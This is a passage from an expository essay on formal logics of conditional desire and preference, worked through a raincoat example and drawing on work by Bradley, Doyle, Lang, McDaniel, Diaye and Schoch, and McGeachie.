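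That doesn't fit someone who is packing a bag and doesn't yet know what the weather will be. She can accept both S2 and S3, but she can't know both that she will be in the rain and that she won't. She supposes each condition in turn and considers what she would want. The formal definition fits both supposing and knowing, because r is only a set of worlds. But supposing something and learning it can have different effects.

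In *Conditional desirability* (1999), Richard Bradley, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes an agent's conditional attitudes from the attitudes she would acquire on learning that the condition is true. He holds that conditional attitudes are part of her present attitudes and come from considering the possibility that the condition is true.

A well-known example about belief, which Edgington takes from Lewis, is "If Reagan worked for the KGB, I'll never find out". A speaker can be confident of this while supposing that Reagan was a spy. If he then discovers that Reagan was a spy, he will give up the belief rather than conclude that he'll never find out.

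Desires can behave in the same way. Suppose someone says, "If my friends are planning a surprise party, I want not to know about it." While she only supposes that there is a party, she compares worlds in which she knows about it with worlds in which she doesn't, and strictly prefers not knowing. If she learns of the party, the worlds in which she doesn't know are no longer possible. Her condition has in effect narrowed from "there is a party" to "there is a party and I know about it". The weak desire survives, as the strengthening theorem requires, but only because there is nothing left to compare, and the strict desire is lost. She may still wish she had never found out, but a program that deletes the worlds it has ruled out can no longer represent that wish.

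Learning can also change how an agent ranks the worlds that remain. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), Bradley says he would prefer to be someone who acts bravely if a bully confronts him, but he predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run. He calls the first a preference about conditionals and the second a conditional preference. The 1991 logic has one ranking of worlds, so it can't represent an agent who ranks bravery above running now but would rank running above bravery in front of the bully. A designer who wanted to represent both preferences would need two rankings and would have to decide which one the program should follow.

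When neither complication arises, supposing and learning lead to the same desires. In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley models how changes of belief change an agent's preferences, assuming that the agent's conditional preferences stay the same. The logic of relative desire has a similar assumption built in, because a restriction removes worlds without reordering those that remain. S2 can then guide both packing in the morning and the choice of clothes once it is raining.

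### How much a coat is worth in the rain

Bradley also measures the strength of conditional desires, which the 1991 logic doesn't do. He works with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition A, written V(A), is the average value of the worlds where A is true, weighted by their probabilities given A. For suppositions about what is in fact the case, such as "suppose it will rain tomorrow", Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, gives this formula for the desirability of B given A:

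V(B | A) = V(A and B) − V(A)

Suppose the four raincoat worlds are equally likely and have these values:

| World | Value |
|---|---|
| dry-bare | 4 |
| dry-coat | 2 |
| rain-coat | −1 |
| rain-bare | −5 |

The desirability of rain is −3, the average of −1 and −5. The desirability of a coat given rain is −1 − (−3) = 2, and that of no coat given rain is −5 − (−3) = −2. If rain were ten points worse both with and without a coat, these results would not change. As Bradley puts it, the measure is only of the difference that something else makes when it rains, not of the desirability of rain itself.

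In this example, his measure ranks the coat above no coat given rain exactly when the strict form of S2 does, because it subtracts the same V(A) on both sides, leaving only the values of the two rain worlds to matter. With more atomic statements, the two approaches can differ. If a coat helps a lot on most rainy days and is a slight nuisance on a few, its average value in the rain can still be higher than going without, but S2 would be false because it requires the coat to be at least as good in every comparison.

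The number also depends on what the agent expects to do. If she is certain that she'll wear a coat when it rains, V(rain) is −1 and the desirability of a coat given rain falls to zero. The desirability of rain given rain is likewise always zero, because it equals V(rain) − V(rain). This resembles the logic, where rain given rain is a trivial desire but never a strict one.

The philosopher James M. Joyce prefers an absolute measure for some purposes. On that measure, the desirability of a coat on the supposition of rain is the desirability of the whole situation in which both are true, here −1. The choice of measure affects comparisons between different suppositions. On Bradley's measure, a coat given rain scores 2, while no coat given dry weather scores only 4 − 3 = 1, because a coat makes more difference in the rain than its absence does in the dry. But dry-bare is still a much better world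 than rain-coat, by 4 to −1, so Bradley's scores don't rank worlds across conditions.

Joyce argues that choosing between actions requires comparing desirability across suppositions. In his example, a woman is deciding whether to go birding or surfing and doesn't know whether a friend will bring binoculars or a wetsuit. Joyce thinks she must compare how desirable it is for the friend to bring binoculars supposing she goes birding with how desirable it is supposing she goes surfing. Bradley replies that she needs only the values of the complete outcomes, such as birding with binoculars or surfing without a wetsuit. She weights each value by the outcome's probability if she chooses that activity, adds up the results for each activity, and picks the one with the higher total.

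Bradley accepts that people can compare desires under different suppositions once the desires have numerical values. He objects to treating "B given A is preferred to D given C" as a basic judgement from which to derive those values. In his view, A and C set the standpoints from which someone evaluates B and D, and nobody can evaluate from two standpoints at once. His own method still requires values for whole outcomes on a common scale. In the raincoat example, those values would determine whether a wet walk in a coat is better than a dry one in a coat, a question S2 and S3 leave open.

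## Desires that also rank worlds outside the condition

Under the restricted reading, only other desires can rank wet worlds against dry ones. S2 also ranks some wet worlds against dry ones if we make its condition part of what is desired, so that the whole sentence becomes one proposition the agent desires unconditionally. There are two obvious ways to do this.

- On the *implication reading*, she desires that "r implies p" be true. For S2, that is "standing in the rain implies wearing a raincoat", which is false only in rain-bare. Rain without a coat is the bad case.
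- On the *conjunction reading*, she desires that "r and p" be true. For S2, that is "I stand in the rain and wear a raincoat", which is true only in rain-coat. Rain with a coat is the good case.

"If I borrow money, I want to pay it back" fits the implication reading better than the conjunction reading, since someone who never borrows has done nothing wrong. The conjunction reading better fits "If my sister visits, I want to cook for her," since the speaker often hopes for both the visit and the dinner.

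The implication reading is the goal "I am not in the rain, or I wear a raincoat", which Wellman and Doyle offered as a remedy. The conjunction reading compares "rain and coat" with all the worlds where that conjunction is false, including both dry worlds. It is easy to confuse with the earlier comparison of "coat and rain" with "no coat and rain", which involves only wet worlds.

### What each reading compares

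Doyle and colleagues discuss the raincoat example only under the restricted reading. The comparisons, counts and derivations below follow from applying their paper's definitions to the two compound propositions, but do not appear in the paper.

Both atomic statements are in the support of "rain implies coat" and of "rain and coat", so neither has to stay fixed when we compare the worlds where the proposition is true with those where it is false. There are only four worlds, so each reading compares one of them with the other three.

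| Reading of S2 | Comparisons | Strict rankings that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | rain-coat ≿ rain-bare | 12 of 24 |
| Implication | dry-bare, dry-coat and rain-coat each ≿ rain-bare | 6 of 24 |
| Conjunction | rain-coat ≿ each of dry-bare, dry-coat and rain-bare | 6 of 24 |

The implication reading ranks rain-bare last and allows any order among the other three worlds, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. The conjunction reading ranks rain-coat first and allows any order among the other three, which also gives six.

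Both lists include rain-coat ≿ rain-bare, so each unrestricted reading entails the restricted one. The entailment holds for any r and p that share no atomic statement. If two worlds satisfy r, differ on p, and match on everything outside the support of p, the world with p makes both compounds true and the other makes both false, so each unrestricted reading compares them too. The converse fails because the restricted reading doesn't rank the dry worlds.

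The entailment covers only weak desires. A strict desire needs just one strict comparison, and under the implication reading dry-bare ≻ rain-bare is enough. Someone who hates rain and is indifferent to coats therefore strictly desires both that rain imply a coat and that rain imply no coat.

This resembles a well-known problem with the logician's "implies", which makes "A implies B" true whenever A is false. In *Indicative Conditionals*, Edgington asks whether "If she touched the wire she got a shock" can be true just because she never touched the wire. The 1991 definition avoids the most serious form of this problem for weak desires. Wanting to stay dry doesn't entail a desire that rain imply a coat, because the second desire also requires rain-coat to be at least as good as rain-bare.

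The problem is worse for other definitions of desire. In *Conditional desires*, the linguist Kai von Fintel starts from the definition that a person wants something if it is true in all the best worlds compatible with her beliefs. He considers someone who wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League and, if they don't, wants Barcelona to win. Dortmund win in all of her best worlds, so "Dortmund not winning implies Barcelona winning" is true in all of them, but so is "Dortmund not winning implies Real Madrid winning". Von Fintel argues that wanting an ordinary conditional to be true can't capture what this fan means. Capturing it requires a restricted desire, which is only about the worlds where Dortmund don't win.

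He also gives a sentence in which the speaker does want a conditional to be true: "We want the light to go on if the door is opened." Material implication captures even this desire poorly, because it would be true of a broken light behind a door that nobody ever opens.

### What a planner gains

Suppose the agent is standing in the rain without a coat, and her program can't offer her one but can direct her to a shelter. Restricted S2 gives it no reason to do so. Under the implication reading, both dry worlds are at least as good as rain-bare, which implies that the shelter won't make things worse. If the program could offer either a coat or a shelter, both would fulfil the desire, and S2 would not rank one above the other.

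The conjunction reading settles that last choice because it makes the world with rain and a coat at least as good as either dry world, so the program can safely hand over the coat. But if the program has no coat, it can't determine whether a shelter is better than getting wet.

Neither reading fully determines whether making the condition false is as good as meeting the desire. Under the implication reading, it is at least as good as failing to meet the desire, and under the conjunction reading, it is no better than meeting the desire.

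The extra information can be dangerous. In the earlier example, a nurse is told to change a patient's dressing if the patient is alive in the morning. If a program stores this instruction as a desire on the implication reading, the patient's death fulfils it. Other things being equal, a world in which the patient dies is then at least as good as one in which the patient lives with an old dressing. Neither the restricted reading nor the conjunction reading compares those two worlds, although the conjunction reading does make living with a new dressing at least as good as dying.

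### Exchanging the condition and the desire

In the 1991 logic, sentences that are true in the same worlds express the same desire. This has an odd effect on both unrestricted readings, because a compound proposition doesn't show which part was the condition.

"Rain implies coat" is true in the same worlds as "no coat implies no rain", so on the implication reading S2 also means "If I am not wearing a coat, I want to be out of the rain." The raincoat agent would accept that. "Rain and coat" is the same proposition as "coat and rain", so on the conjunction reading S2 also means "If I am wearing a coat, I want to stand in the rain." She would reject that, because under S1 she wants to stay out of the rain whatever she is wearing.

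The restricted reading keeps all these sentences apart. "Coat, given rain" compares rain-coat with rain-bare, while "rain, given coat" compares rain-coat with dry-coat.

The same exchange causes trouble for desires about one's own beliefs. One principle in *A Puzzle About Desire* is that a rational agent wants to believe a claim only if it is true, which the paper writes as a desire for "I believe it" to imply "it is true". Another is that someone who desires an implication and knows its first part is true desires its second part. Together, these principles imply that if an agent believes her friend is ill, and knows that she believes it, she wants him to be ill.

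In the 1991 logic, the second principle is sound if knowing something means restricting the worlds to those where it is true. The principle is then the entailment from the implication reading to the restricted one. The first principle causes the trouble. On the implication reading, believing that the friend is ill when he is well can be no better than believing it when he is ill, but she would much rather be wrong. Her desire is closer to a restricted one with the parts exchanged, in which she wants not to believe that he is ill, given that he is well. This desire does not involve comparing worlds where he is ill with worlds where he is well. The paper describes the puzzle as surprisingly hard to solve and suggests that even decision-theoretic accounts of desire face it, so this diagnosis may not cover every version.

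### How the three sentences collapse

On the restricted reading, S1, S2 and S3 together put the four worlds in the order dry-bare, dry-coat, rain-coat, rain-bare. The unrestricted readings do not yield all of that order. S1 yields the same two comparisons on every reading, dry-bare ≿ rain-bare and dry-coat ≿ rain-coat.

On the implication reading, S3 says that staying out of the rain implies wearing no coat, which is false only in dry-coat. The other two sentences therefore require:

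- **S2:** dry-bare, dry-coat and rain-coat are each at least as good as rain-bare.
- **S3:** dry-bare, rain-coat and rain-bare are each at least as good as dry-coat.

S2 and S3 already tie dry-coat with rain-bare, because each sentence puts a different world at the bottom. Wearing an unnecessary coat on a dry day is now exactly as bad as getting soaked. S1 then brings rain-coat down to the same level:

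dry-coat ≿ rain-coat ≿ rain-bare ≿ dry-coat

The first step comes from S1, the second from S2 and the third from S3. All three worlds are tied, and dry-bare is at least as good as any of them. S2 therefore no longer makes a coat in the rain better than no coat.

On the conjunction reading, the tie forms at the top:

- **S2:** rain-coat is at least as good as each of the other three worlds.
- **S3:** dry-bare is at least as good as each of the other three worlds.

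These two sentences tie rain-coat with dry-bare. S1 adds dry-coat ≿ rain-coat, and S3 requires dry-bare ≿ dry-coat, so dry-coat is tied with them too. Only rain-bare can be worse, so S2 can still rank rain-coat strictly above it. S3 can no longer be strict, because wearing a coat in dry weather is now as good as going without one.

Both collapses are instances of the no-tradeoffs theorem. The ceteris paribus clause can't prevent them, because S2 and S3 now concern both the rain and the coat, which leaves nothing else in the example to hold fixed. Adding a statement about the dog's fleas doesn't help, since the same ties appear both among the worlds where the dog has fleas and among those where it doesn't.

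Minimal modification leaves a world unchanged if it already satisfies the sentence, but using it in the same definition doesn't help either. We still have to compare dry-coat with rain-bare under S2 when we start from dry-coat, and rain-bare with dry-coat under S3 when we start from rain-bare.

Requiring all three desires to be strict does not help either. On the implication reading, an agent who ranks dry-bare above a three-way tie satisfies the strict forms of S1, S2 and S3, because each has at least one strict comparison. A program that checks its stored desires for contradictions would find none unless it required *every* comparison to be strict, since dry-coat would then have to be better than itself.

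### When the agent welcomes the condition

S2 and S3 don't have to receive the same reading. Combining them in different ways with S1 gives very different results.

| Reading of S2 | Reading of S3 | Result with S1 |
|---|---|---|
| restricted | restricted | dry-bare ≿ dry-coat ≿ rain-coat ≿ rain-bare |
| implication | implication | dry-bare ≿ the other three, which are tied |
| conjunction | conjunction | dry-bare, dry-coat and rain-coat are tied, and each ≿ rain-bare |
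| implication | conjunction | dry-bare ≿ dry-coat ≿ rain-coat ≿ rain-bare |
| conjunction | implication | all four are tied |

The fourth row gives the same result as the restricted reading. The condition in S2 is unwelcome, since the agent doesn't want to be in the rain. Going without a coat makes that bad situation worse, so we can reasonably rank rain-bare as the worst case. The condition in S3 is welcome, and going without a coat makes a good situation better, so we can reasonably rank dry-bare as the best case. The last row reverses both choices, which eliminates the whole ranking.

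But the restricted reading and S1 together already put rain-bare at the bottom and dry-bare at the top, so the successful combination adds nothing. A designer who knows how the agent feels about the condition can therefore state that separately and leave the conditional desire restricted. A designer who doesn't know has to guess which unrestricted reading to use, and a wrong guess can erase desires the agent expressed.

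### Desires that lapse

The three readings also suggest different answers about whether the agent got what she wanted, as expressed in S2, on a single dry day. She did on the implication reading, because "rain implies coat" is true on a dry day, but not on the conjunction reading, because "rain and coat" is false. The restricted reading doesn't compare that day with any other, which suggests that the question doesn't arise.

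Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley (not Richard Bradley) defended this third answer in "Desires" (*Mind*, 2008). On their account, every desire has an object and a condition. If the condition is true, the desire is satisfied or frustrated depending on whether its object is true. If the condition is false, the desire is *cancelled*, meaning neither satisfied nor frustrated.

*Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, describes two comparisons that McDaniel and Bradley use. The first is with a conditional bet, which is off if its condition fails, so nobody wins or loses. The second is with the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that the question whether "The king of France is wise" is true or false doesn't arise, because there is no such king. For unconditional desires, McDaniel and Bradley use a condition that is always true, as Doyle and colleagues do.

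McDaniel and Bradley's main argument concerns cases where someone wants something only on the condition that she still wants it. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs the argument with a man called Tom, who wants to eat and then loses the desire. On the standard view, a desire is satisfied if the desired proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. Tom's earlier desire would therefore be satisfied if he ate anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he went to bed without eating. McDaniel and Bradley find both verdicts plainly wrong.

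Other philosophers had tried to keep a single proposition by making it conditional, such as "if I still want to eat, I eat". If "if" is the logician's implication, this repeats the problem with the implication reading, because Tom satisfies his desire by going to bed. McDaniel and Bradley's solution has a complication too, because Tom's desire is conditional on his still having that very desire, and so a statement of its condition has to mention a conditional desire. Shaw notes that they recognise this and adopt a more complex analysis to deal with it.

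Von Fintel lists McDaniel and Bradley among the defenders of restricted desires, and one of the formal devices he considers comes close to cancellation. It uses Nuel Belnap's three-valued conditional, in which "if p, q" is true when p and q are both true, false when p is true and q is false, and has the third value when p is false. If wanting such a conditional means ranking only the worlds where it is true or false, the ranking excludes the worlds where p is false. For S2, the ranking then covers only rain-coat and rain-bare, the same two worlds as in the 1991 logic.

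### Whether cancellation is needed

Shaw argues that the case of Tom doesn't require a third outcome, because "satisfied" has more than one meaning. It can mean that the desired proposition is true, or that the desire ends in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats. A man with an insatiable desire to eat can satisfy it in the first sense, by eating, without the desire ever ending.

If Tom eats after losing his desire, the proposition that he eats is true, but his desire can't end normally because it has already ended. Shaw concludes that McDaniel and Bradley get a contradiction only by switching between these two meanings of "satisfied". If Tom goes to bed instead, the proposition is false and the desire didn't end normally, so the desire is unsatisfied in either sense.

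This is a good reply for desires that have disappeared, but S2 is different. On a dry day the agent still wants a coat if it rains, so we can't explain her situation by saying that her desire ended too early. Shaw concludes only that the examples McDaniel and Bradley use don't force anyone to accept their account, which might still be justified if it solves other puzzles.

Another worry is that cancellation is too easy to apply. McDaniel and Bradley suggested that even a wish for Bob to be happy is conditional on its not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. The blogger replies that he would still want Bob to be happy in that case, but would want to avoid the deaths even more, so the desire is outweighed rather than cancelled. Ben Bradley agreed in a comment under the post. A ceteris paribus desire needs no such condition, because it compares Bob's being happy with his being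 unhappy while the number of deaths stays the same.

The blogger also discusses someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks she really wants the conjunction of tea and sugar. His test is whether lacking the object is in some sense bad from her point of view. If there is no sugar, she is disappointed, so her desire is frustrated. By the same test, S2 is not a desire for a conjunction, since the raincoat agent does not regret a dry day without a coat.

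In *theorizing about desire* (2008), the blogger reports Liz Harman's objection that many apparently conditional desires are unconditional ones that the person hasn't thought through. For example, a child who wants to be a fireman takes it for granted that he will still want this as an adult. The blogger answers that treating the desire as conditional explains why the adult is no worse off if he has lost interest and become something else. Harman's suggestion is plausible for the child, but it doesn't fit the raincoat agent, who has considered the dry case and stated a different desire for it.

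Unstated conditions may still be common. The blog post *desires based on false beliefs* (2010) argues that a vengeful person usually wants his target to suffer only on the presupposition that the target injured him. If the target turns out to be innocent, the desire is cancelled. A program that recorded only "I want him to suffer" would keep acting on that desire even after the target was found innocent.

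### Desire and preference

In the 1991 logic of Doyle and colleagues, when p and r are atomic statements, desiring "p given r" amounts to preferring "r and p" to "r and not p", other things being equal. In their philosophical account, McDaniel and Bradley hold that a conditional desire implies such a preference, but not the reverse.

The blogger illustrates the gap with chocolate. If he is going to crave chocolate, he would prefer to eat some, yet he may have no desire for chocolate now, even a conditional one. A reader adds that someone might prefer having a painful, slowly fatal disease and dying quickly to having it and dying slowly, but it seems wrong to say that she desires a quick death.

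The blogger asks what else a desire needs. The extra element can't be a wish for the condition to come true, because then the desire might as well be an unconditional one for both things. Ben Bradley answers that a desire is "something warmer" than a preference, with a pull like that of an urge. In his view, preferences can result from urges, aversions, likes and value judgments, which are the fundamental states. The blogger finds this natural but asks whether the difference has any normative significance. It may have little for a program choosing between outcomes, since a preference is enough to determine which of two wet worlds the program should bring about.

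Another comment under the post suggests a difference that would matter to a program. Someone who desires p given r might also prefer to have that desire satisfied rather than cancelled. For S2, this makes rain-coat at least as good as both dry worlds. Together with rain-coat ≿ rain-bare, that is the conjunction reading, so it leads to the same collapse. It also misdescribes the raincoat agent, who doesn't want to go out in the rain just to satisfy her desire for a coat.

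The blogger makes a similar comparison in suggesting that utilitarians count satisfied desires as good, frustrated ones as bad and cancelled ones as neither. If each desire ranked whole worlds in that order, S2 would put the dry worlds between rain-coat and rain-bare, and S3 would put the rain worlds between dry-bare and dry-coat. Adding S1 would tie all four worlds. The suggestion can work only if each desire contributes a separate amount to a world's value, so that the good of staying dry can outweigh the good of having a coat in the rain.

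## Conditional desires as gains and losses of utility

If each desire contributes a separate amount to a world's value, a program can add up the amounts and rank worlds by their totals. Jérôme Lang took this approach in *Conditional Desires and Utilities* (1996), using an agent's conditional desires to build *utility functions*, which assign higher numbers to better worlds. Van der Torre and Weydert extended his framework in *Parameters for Utilitarian Desires in a Qualitative Decision Theory* (2001), and the three developed the idea together in 2002. They treat a desire as a penalty for violating it, a reward for fulfilling it, or both.

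Take a desire "p if r" and give it a positive weight w.

- As a *loss*, it subtracts w from every world where r is true and p is false, and leaves other worlds alone.
- As a *gain*, it adds w to every world where r and p are both true, and leaves other worlds alone.

The loss applies to the same bad case as in the implication reading, and the gain applies to the same good case as in the conjunction reading. In both versions, worlds where r is false neither gain nor lose utility.

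Lang's survey of preference languages, *Logical representation of preference & nonmonotonic reasoning*, illustrates this addition of gains and losses with an academic hiring decision. The employer can hire at most three of five candidates, who are worth 10 (D), 8 (E), 6 (A), 4 (B) and 2 (C). Hiring at least one candidate who can teach logic (B or C) adds 5, and hiring at least one who can teach databases (A or C) adds 6. A and B would join the same group, as would D and E, and hiring both members of either pair subtracts 3.

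Hiring A, D and E scores 27: 6 + 10 + 8 for the candidates, plus 6 for databases, minus 3 for pairing D with E. Lang ranks C, D and E first with 31, but that total omits the pairing penalty. The correct total is 28, so the best team is A, C and D with 29. Candidate C is on the best team despite having the lowest individual value, because she can teach both subjects.

### The raincoat example in numbers

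Suppose S1 (stay out of the rain) has weight 2, S2 (a coat if it rains) has weight 3, and S3 (no coat if it doesn't) has weight 1. S1 has no condition, so it applies in every world. Treated as a loss, it lowers the agent's utility by 2 in the rain, and treated as a gain, it raises her utility by 2 out of the rain.

| World | Losses | Total | Gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry-bare | none | 0 | S1: 2, S3: 1 | 3 |
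| dry-coat | S3: 1 | −1 | S1: 2 | 2 |
| rain-coat | S1: 2 | −2 | S2: 3 | 3 |
| rain-bare | S1: 2, S2: 3 | −5 | none | 0 |

The losses give the same order as the three sentences did on the restricted reading. The gains rank rain-coat and dry-bare equally, both above dry-coat.

The two columns of totals agree about coats. In the rain, wearing one is worth 3 more than not wearing one, and in the dry it is worth 1 less. They disagree only when we compare a wet world with a dry one. The reason is a simple identity. In every world where r is true,

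loss = gain − w.

When r and p are both true, the loss is 0 and the gain is w. When r is true and p is false, the loss is −w and the gain is 0. In both cases, the gain minus the loss is w. When r is false, the gain and the loss are both 0, so the difference is 0.

These differences add up when we sum the desires. S1 and S3 apply in the dry worlds, so the totals for losses there are 2 + 1 = 3 lower than the totals for gains. S1 and S2 apply in the rain worlds, where the difference is 2 + 3 = 5. Switching from losses to gains therefore raises the utility of both rain worlds by 2 relative to both dry ones.

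Switching from losses to gains favours the circumstances about which the agent has the most, or the strongest, desires. Suppose a host has a dozen firm wishes about how a dinner party should go. If satisfying a wish counts as a gain, the prospect of a well-run party gives her a reason to invite people. She has a reason to stay in alone if violating a wish counts as a loss, because even a perfect party would only avoid losses.

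Because S1 is unconditional, switching from losses to gains changes its contribution equally in every world. But changing S1's weight can cancel the switch's effect on the differences in utility between worlds. With S1 at weight 4 instead of 2, the gains come to 5, 4, 3 and 0, which is 5 more in each world than the original losses. An interviewer who asks the agent how much she minds the rain therefore can't interpret her answer without knowing whether wearing a coat in the rain counts as a gain or avoids a loss.

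### Why the ties disappear

The same readings tied most of the worlds when treated as hard constraints on the preference order. For example, the implication reading of S3 required rain-bare to be at least as good as dry-coat, and S2 required the reverse, so the two worlds had to be equally good.

The loss for S3 alone ranks the worlds that way, with dry-coat at −1 and the other three at 0. But S1 and S2 together subtract 5 from rain-bare, which puts it well below dry-coat. Each desire now constrains only its own contribution to a world's utility, not the total. The gains work the same way. They tie rain-coat with dry-bare, but only because the weights of S1 and S3 add up to the weight of S2. Almost any other weights would separate the two worlds.

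The drawback is that a strong desire can override a weak one even where the speaker didn't mean it to. When desires are read as gains, rain-coat scores 3 and dry-coat scores 2, so an agent who is wearing a coat would rather be in the rain. That contradicts S1 on its ceteris paribus reading. S1 is respected only if it weighs at least as much as S2 when desires are read as gains, and at least as much as S3 when they are read as losses.

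Mixing the two can make this worse. The earlier combination that tied all four worlds treated S2 as a conjunction and S3 as an implication. Its numerical counterpart counts S2 as a gain and S3 as a loss. If S1 is a loss too, the totals are:

- dry-bare: 0
- dry-coat: −1
- rain-coat: −2 + 3 = 1
- rain-bare: −2

These numbers produce no ties, but a program using them would have the agent put on a coat and go out into the rain. Counting S2 as a loss and S3 as a gain gives 1, 0, −2 and −5, which is the order she wanted.

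A program that adds weights also draws conclusions from what the agent has not said, because it treats a missing desire as one with weight zero, whereas the logic of relative desire leaves the worlds unranked. If she states only S2 and S3, the losses are 0 for rain-coat and −1 for dry-coat, so the program ranks rain-coat above dry-coat. When she adds S1, the ranking reverses. With ceteris paribus statements, a new statement can add comparisons but never withdraw one. Lang calls them "monotonic and cautious" and notes that almost all the other languages in his survey lack this property.

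### Strength, lifting and polarity

Researchers had not agreed on which logical laws desires obey, so van der Torre and Weydert made the disputed choices adjustable. In their account, each desire has three parameters.

*Strength* is the importance of the desire, which the weights 2, 3 and 1 express in the raincoat example.

*Polarity* is the relation between the gain from fulfilling a desire and the loss from violating it. Pure gains and pure losses are the two extremes. Between them, suppose the agent counts a fraction *a* of every weight as a gain and the rest as a loss. Dry-coat then scores −1 + 3*a* and rain-coat scores −2 + 5*a*, which are equal when *a* is one half. Below that, she prefers dry-coat, in agreement with S1, and above it she prefers rain-coat.

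*Lifting* determines the utility of a proposition from the utilities of the worlds in which it is true. S1 concerns the proposition "I stand in the rain", which is true in two worlds, and their utilities can be combined in several ways. Calculated from gains, the utilities are 3 and 2 for the dry worlds and 3 and 0 for the rain worlds.

| Rule for comparing dry with rain | Dry | Rain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
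| best world against best world | 3 | 3 | tie |
| worst against worst | 2 | 0 | dry is better |
| average against average, if equally likely | 2.5 | 1.5 | dry is better |
| worst dry against best rain | 2 | 3 | rain is better |

The last row is the all-against-all test. With the losses, staying dry is preferred under all four rules. Whether the agent's utility function supports her statement that she wants to stay dry can therefore depend on the combination of lifting and polarity.

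Adding up rewards and penalties is a further choice. Lang allows a designer to combine the rewards by one rule and the penalties by another before combining the two results. For instance, one could add up the rewards but count only the heaviest penalty. Using losses alone, rain-bare would then score −3 instead of −5, because the penalty for S2 would count and the lighter one for S1 would not. A coat in the rain would be worth 1 instead of 3, so the identity between gains and losses would no longer carry over to the totals.

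### From preferences back to desires

An economist might instead start with an agent's preferences and ask whether a list of weighted desires could explain them. Marc-Arthur Diaye and Daniel Schoch proved a theorem about this, first in a working paper, *Preferences as Desire Fulfilment* (2003), and then in a journal version, *Preference as fulfilment of desires* (2009).

Their desires are conditional and can be positive (gains), negative (losses) or both (mixtures). They assume a complete and transitive preference order but no preferential independence, so a coat can be good in the rain and bad in dry weather. The theorem characterises the preference orders that fit the logical structure of a given set of desires and have an *additive representation* over them, meaning a utility function that sums one contribution per desire.

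The raincoat example shows why not every order qualifies. Six strict rankings of the four worlds satisfy S2 and S3 on the restricted reading. With positive weights for S1, S2 and S3, losses can produce only the three that put dry-bare first, because it is the only world that violates nothing. Gains can produce only the three that put rain-bare last, because it is the only world that fulfils nothing. Two of the six rankings can be produced either way. Neither method can produce the ranking of an agent who loves the rain and puts both rain worlds above both dry ones.

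By the second half of the theorem, each utility function representing the preferences has at most one such decomposition. If we know that the losses are 0, −1, −2 and −5, we can work out the weights. Dry-coat gives 1 for S3, rain-coat gives 2 for S1, and the difference between the two rain worlds gives 3 for S2. The order of the worlds alone does not determine the weights, since weights of 2, 1 and 1 for S1, S2 and S3 produce the same order with totals of 0, −1, −2 and −3. In the working paper, Diaye and Schoch add that if the preferences come with meaningful differences or ratios, the strengths of the desires lie on a common ratio scale, so it makes sense to call one desire three times as strong as another.

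Uniqueness needs a restriction on the set of desires. The working paper requires that the desires not *supervene* on each other, which roughly means that the status of some desires must not settle the status of another. *Preference as fulfilment of desires* loosely describes this requirement as mutual logical independence. S1, S2 and S3 meet the requirement if all three are pure losses or all three are pure gains.

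They stop meeting it if S2 has both a gain and a loss. S2 can be fulfilled or violated only when it is raining, so the status of S2 determines that of S1. The weights are then no longer unique, because we can lower the loss for S1 by 1, lower the gain for S2 by 1 and raise the loss for S2 by 1 without changing the utility of any world.

This complicates one of the model's attractions, that it can represent loss aversion (the well-documented tendency for disappointment to weigh more than fulfilment). A coat in the rain is worth 3 more than no coat whether S2 has a gain of 1 and a loss of 2 or a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, so her choices among wet worlds can't distinguish the two cases. Comparisons between wet and dry worlds could, but only if we already knew how much she dislikes the rain for its own sake.

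### Numbers from ceteris paribus statements

McGeachie and Doyle also build utility functions, but they start from ceteris paribus comparisons and don't ask the agent for weights. Their method first rewrites each statement as a pair of patterns. If the first digit stands for rain and the second for a coat, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the three sentences in their strict forms become:

- **S1:** 0∗ ≻ 1∗
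- **S2:** 11 ≻ 10
- **S3:** 00 ≻ 01

The star means that the feature can have either value but must have the same value on both sides.

The next step is a *model graph*, which has a point for each world and an arrow from the better world to the worse one for every comparison. One world is preferred to another if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. A path that returns to its starting point reveals that the statements contradict each other. If there is no such loop, the program can read a utility for each world from its position in the graph. McGeachie and Doyle give four ways to do this:

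- the *minimizing* function counts the steps on the longest path leading down from the world;
- the *descendant* function counts all the worlds reachable from it;
- the *maximizing* function takes the length of the longest path in the graph and subtracts the longest path leading into the world;
- the *topological* function lists all the worlds in one line that respects the arrows, and scores each by its place.

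With all three sentences, the graph has a path from dry-bare through dry-coat and rain-coat to rain-bare. The first three functions all give the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the fourth gives the same order.

The functions differ when the statements leave gaps. Suppose the program has only S2, so the graph has a single arrow from rain-coat to rain-bare.

| World | Minimizing | Maximizing |
|---|---|---|
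| dry-bare | 0 | 1 |
| dry-coat | 0 | 1 |
| rain-coat | 1 | 1 |
| rain-bare | 0 | 0 |

The minimizing function is the gain function for S2 with weight 1, and the maximizing function is the loss function plus 1. The first gives worlds that the statements don't mention the lowest possible score, and the second gives them the highest. McGeachie and Doyle say that a designer may order unrelated worlds as convenient. This freedom is harmless if the program only compares worlds that the statements connect. But if the program uses the scores to choose between a wet walk and a dry one, it is following the designer's choice of function rather than anything the agent said.

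McGeachie extends the method to conditional statements in his master's thesis (2002), which has the same title as the joint paper. He treats "if r then p over q" as equivalent to "r and p over r and q" whenever r shares no atomic statement with p or q. This equivalence holds for S2 but fails for a condition such as "it rains or snows", as the coat-and-umbrella example showed.

When r shares an atomic statement with p or q, he proposes another definition, which changes both worlds to make r true before comparing them. This still fails for "If I am standing in the rain, I want to be out of it", because making r true turns the dry world into a rainy one, and the comparison is then between a world and itself.

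Large graphs are a practical problem. Four rules over four features can put all 16 worlds in a single line, and adding a feature and a rule doubles its length. McGeachie and Doyle leave open how hard the problem is in general, since simpler formulas exist for such orders.

Their remedy is to split the features into clusters, build a small utility function for each cluster, and add the results with suitable scaling factors. A worked example in McGeachie's thesis has sixteen rules and nine features, which fall into five clusters of at most three features each. The clusters' graphs have 22 points in total, whereas a single graph for all nine features would have 512.

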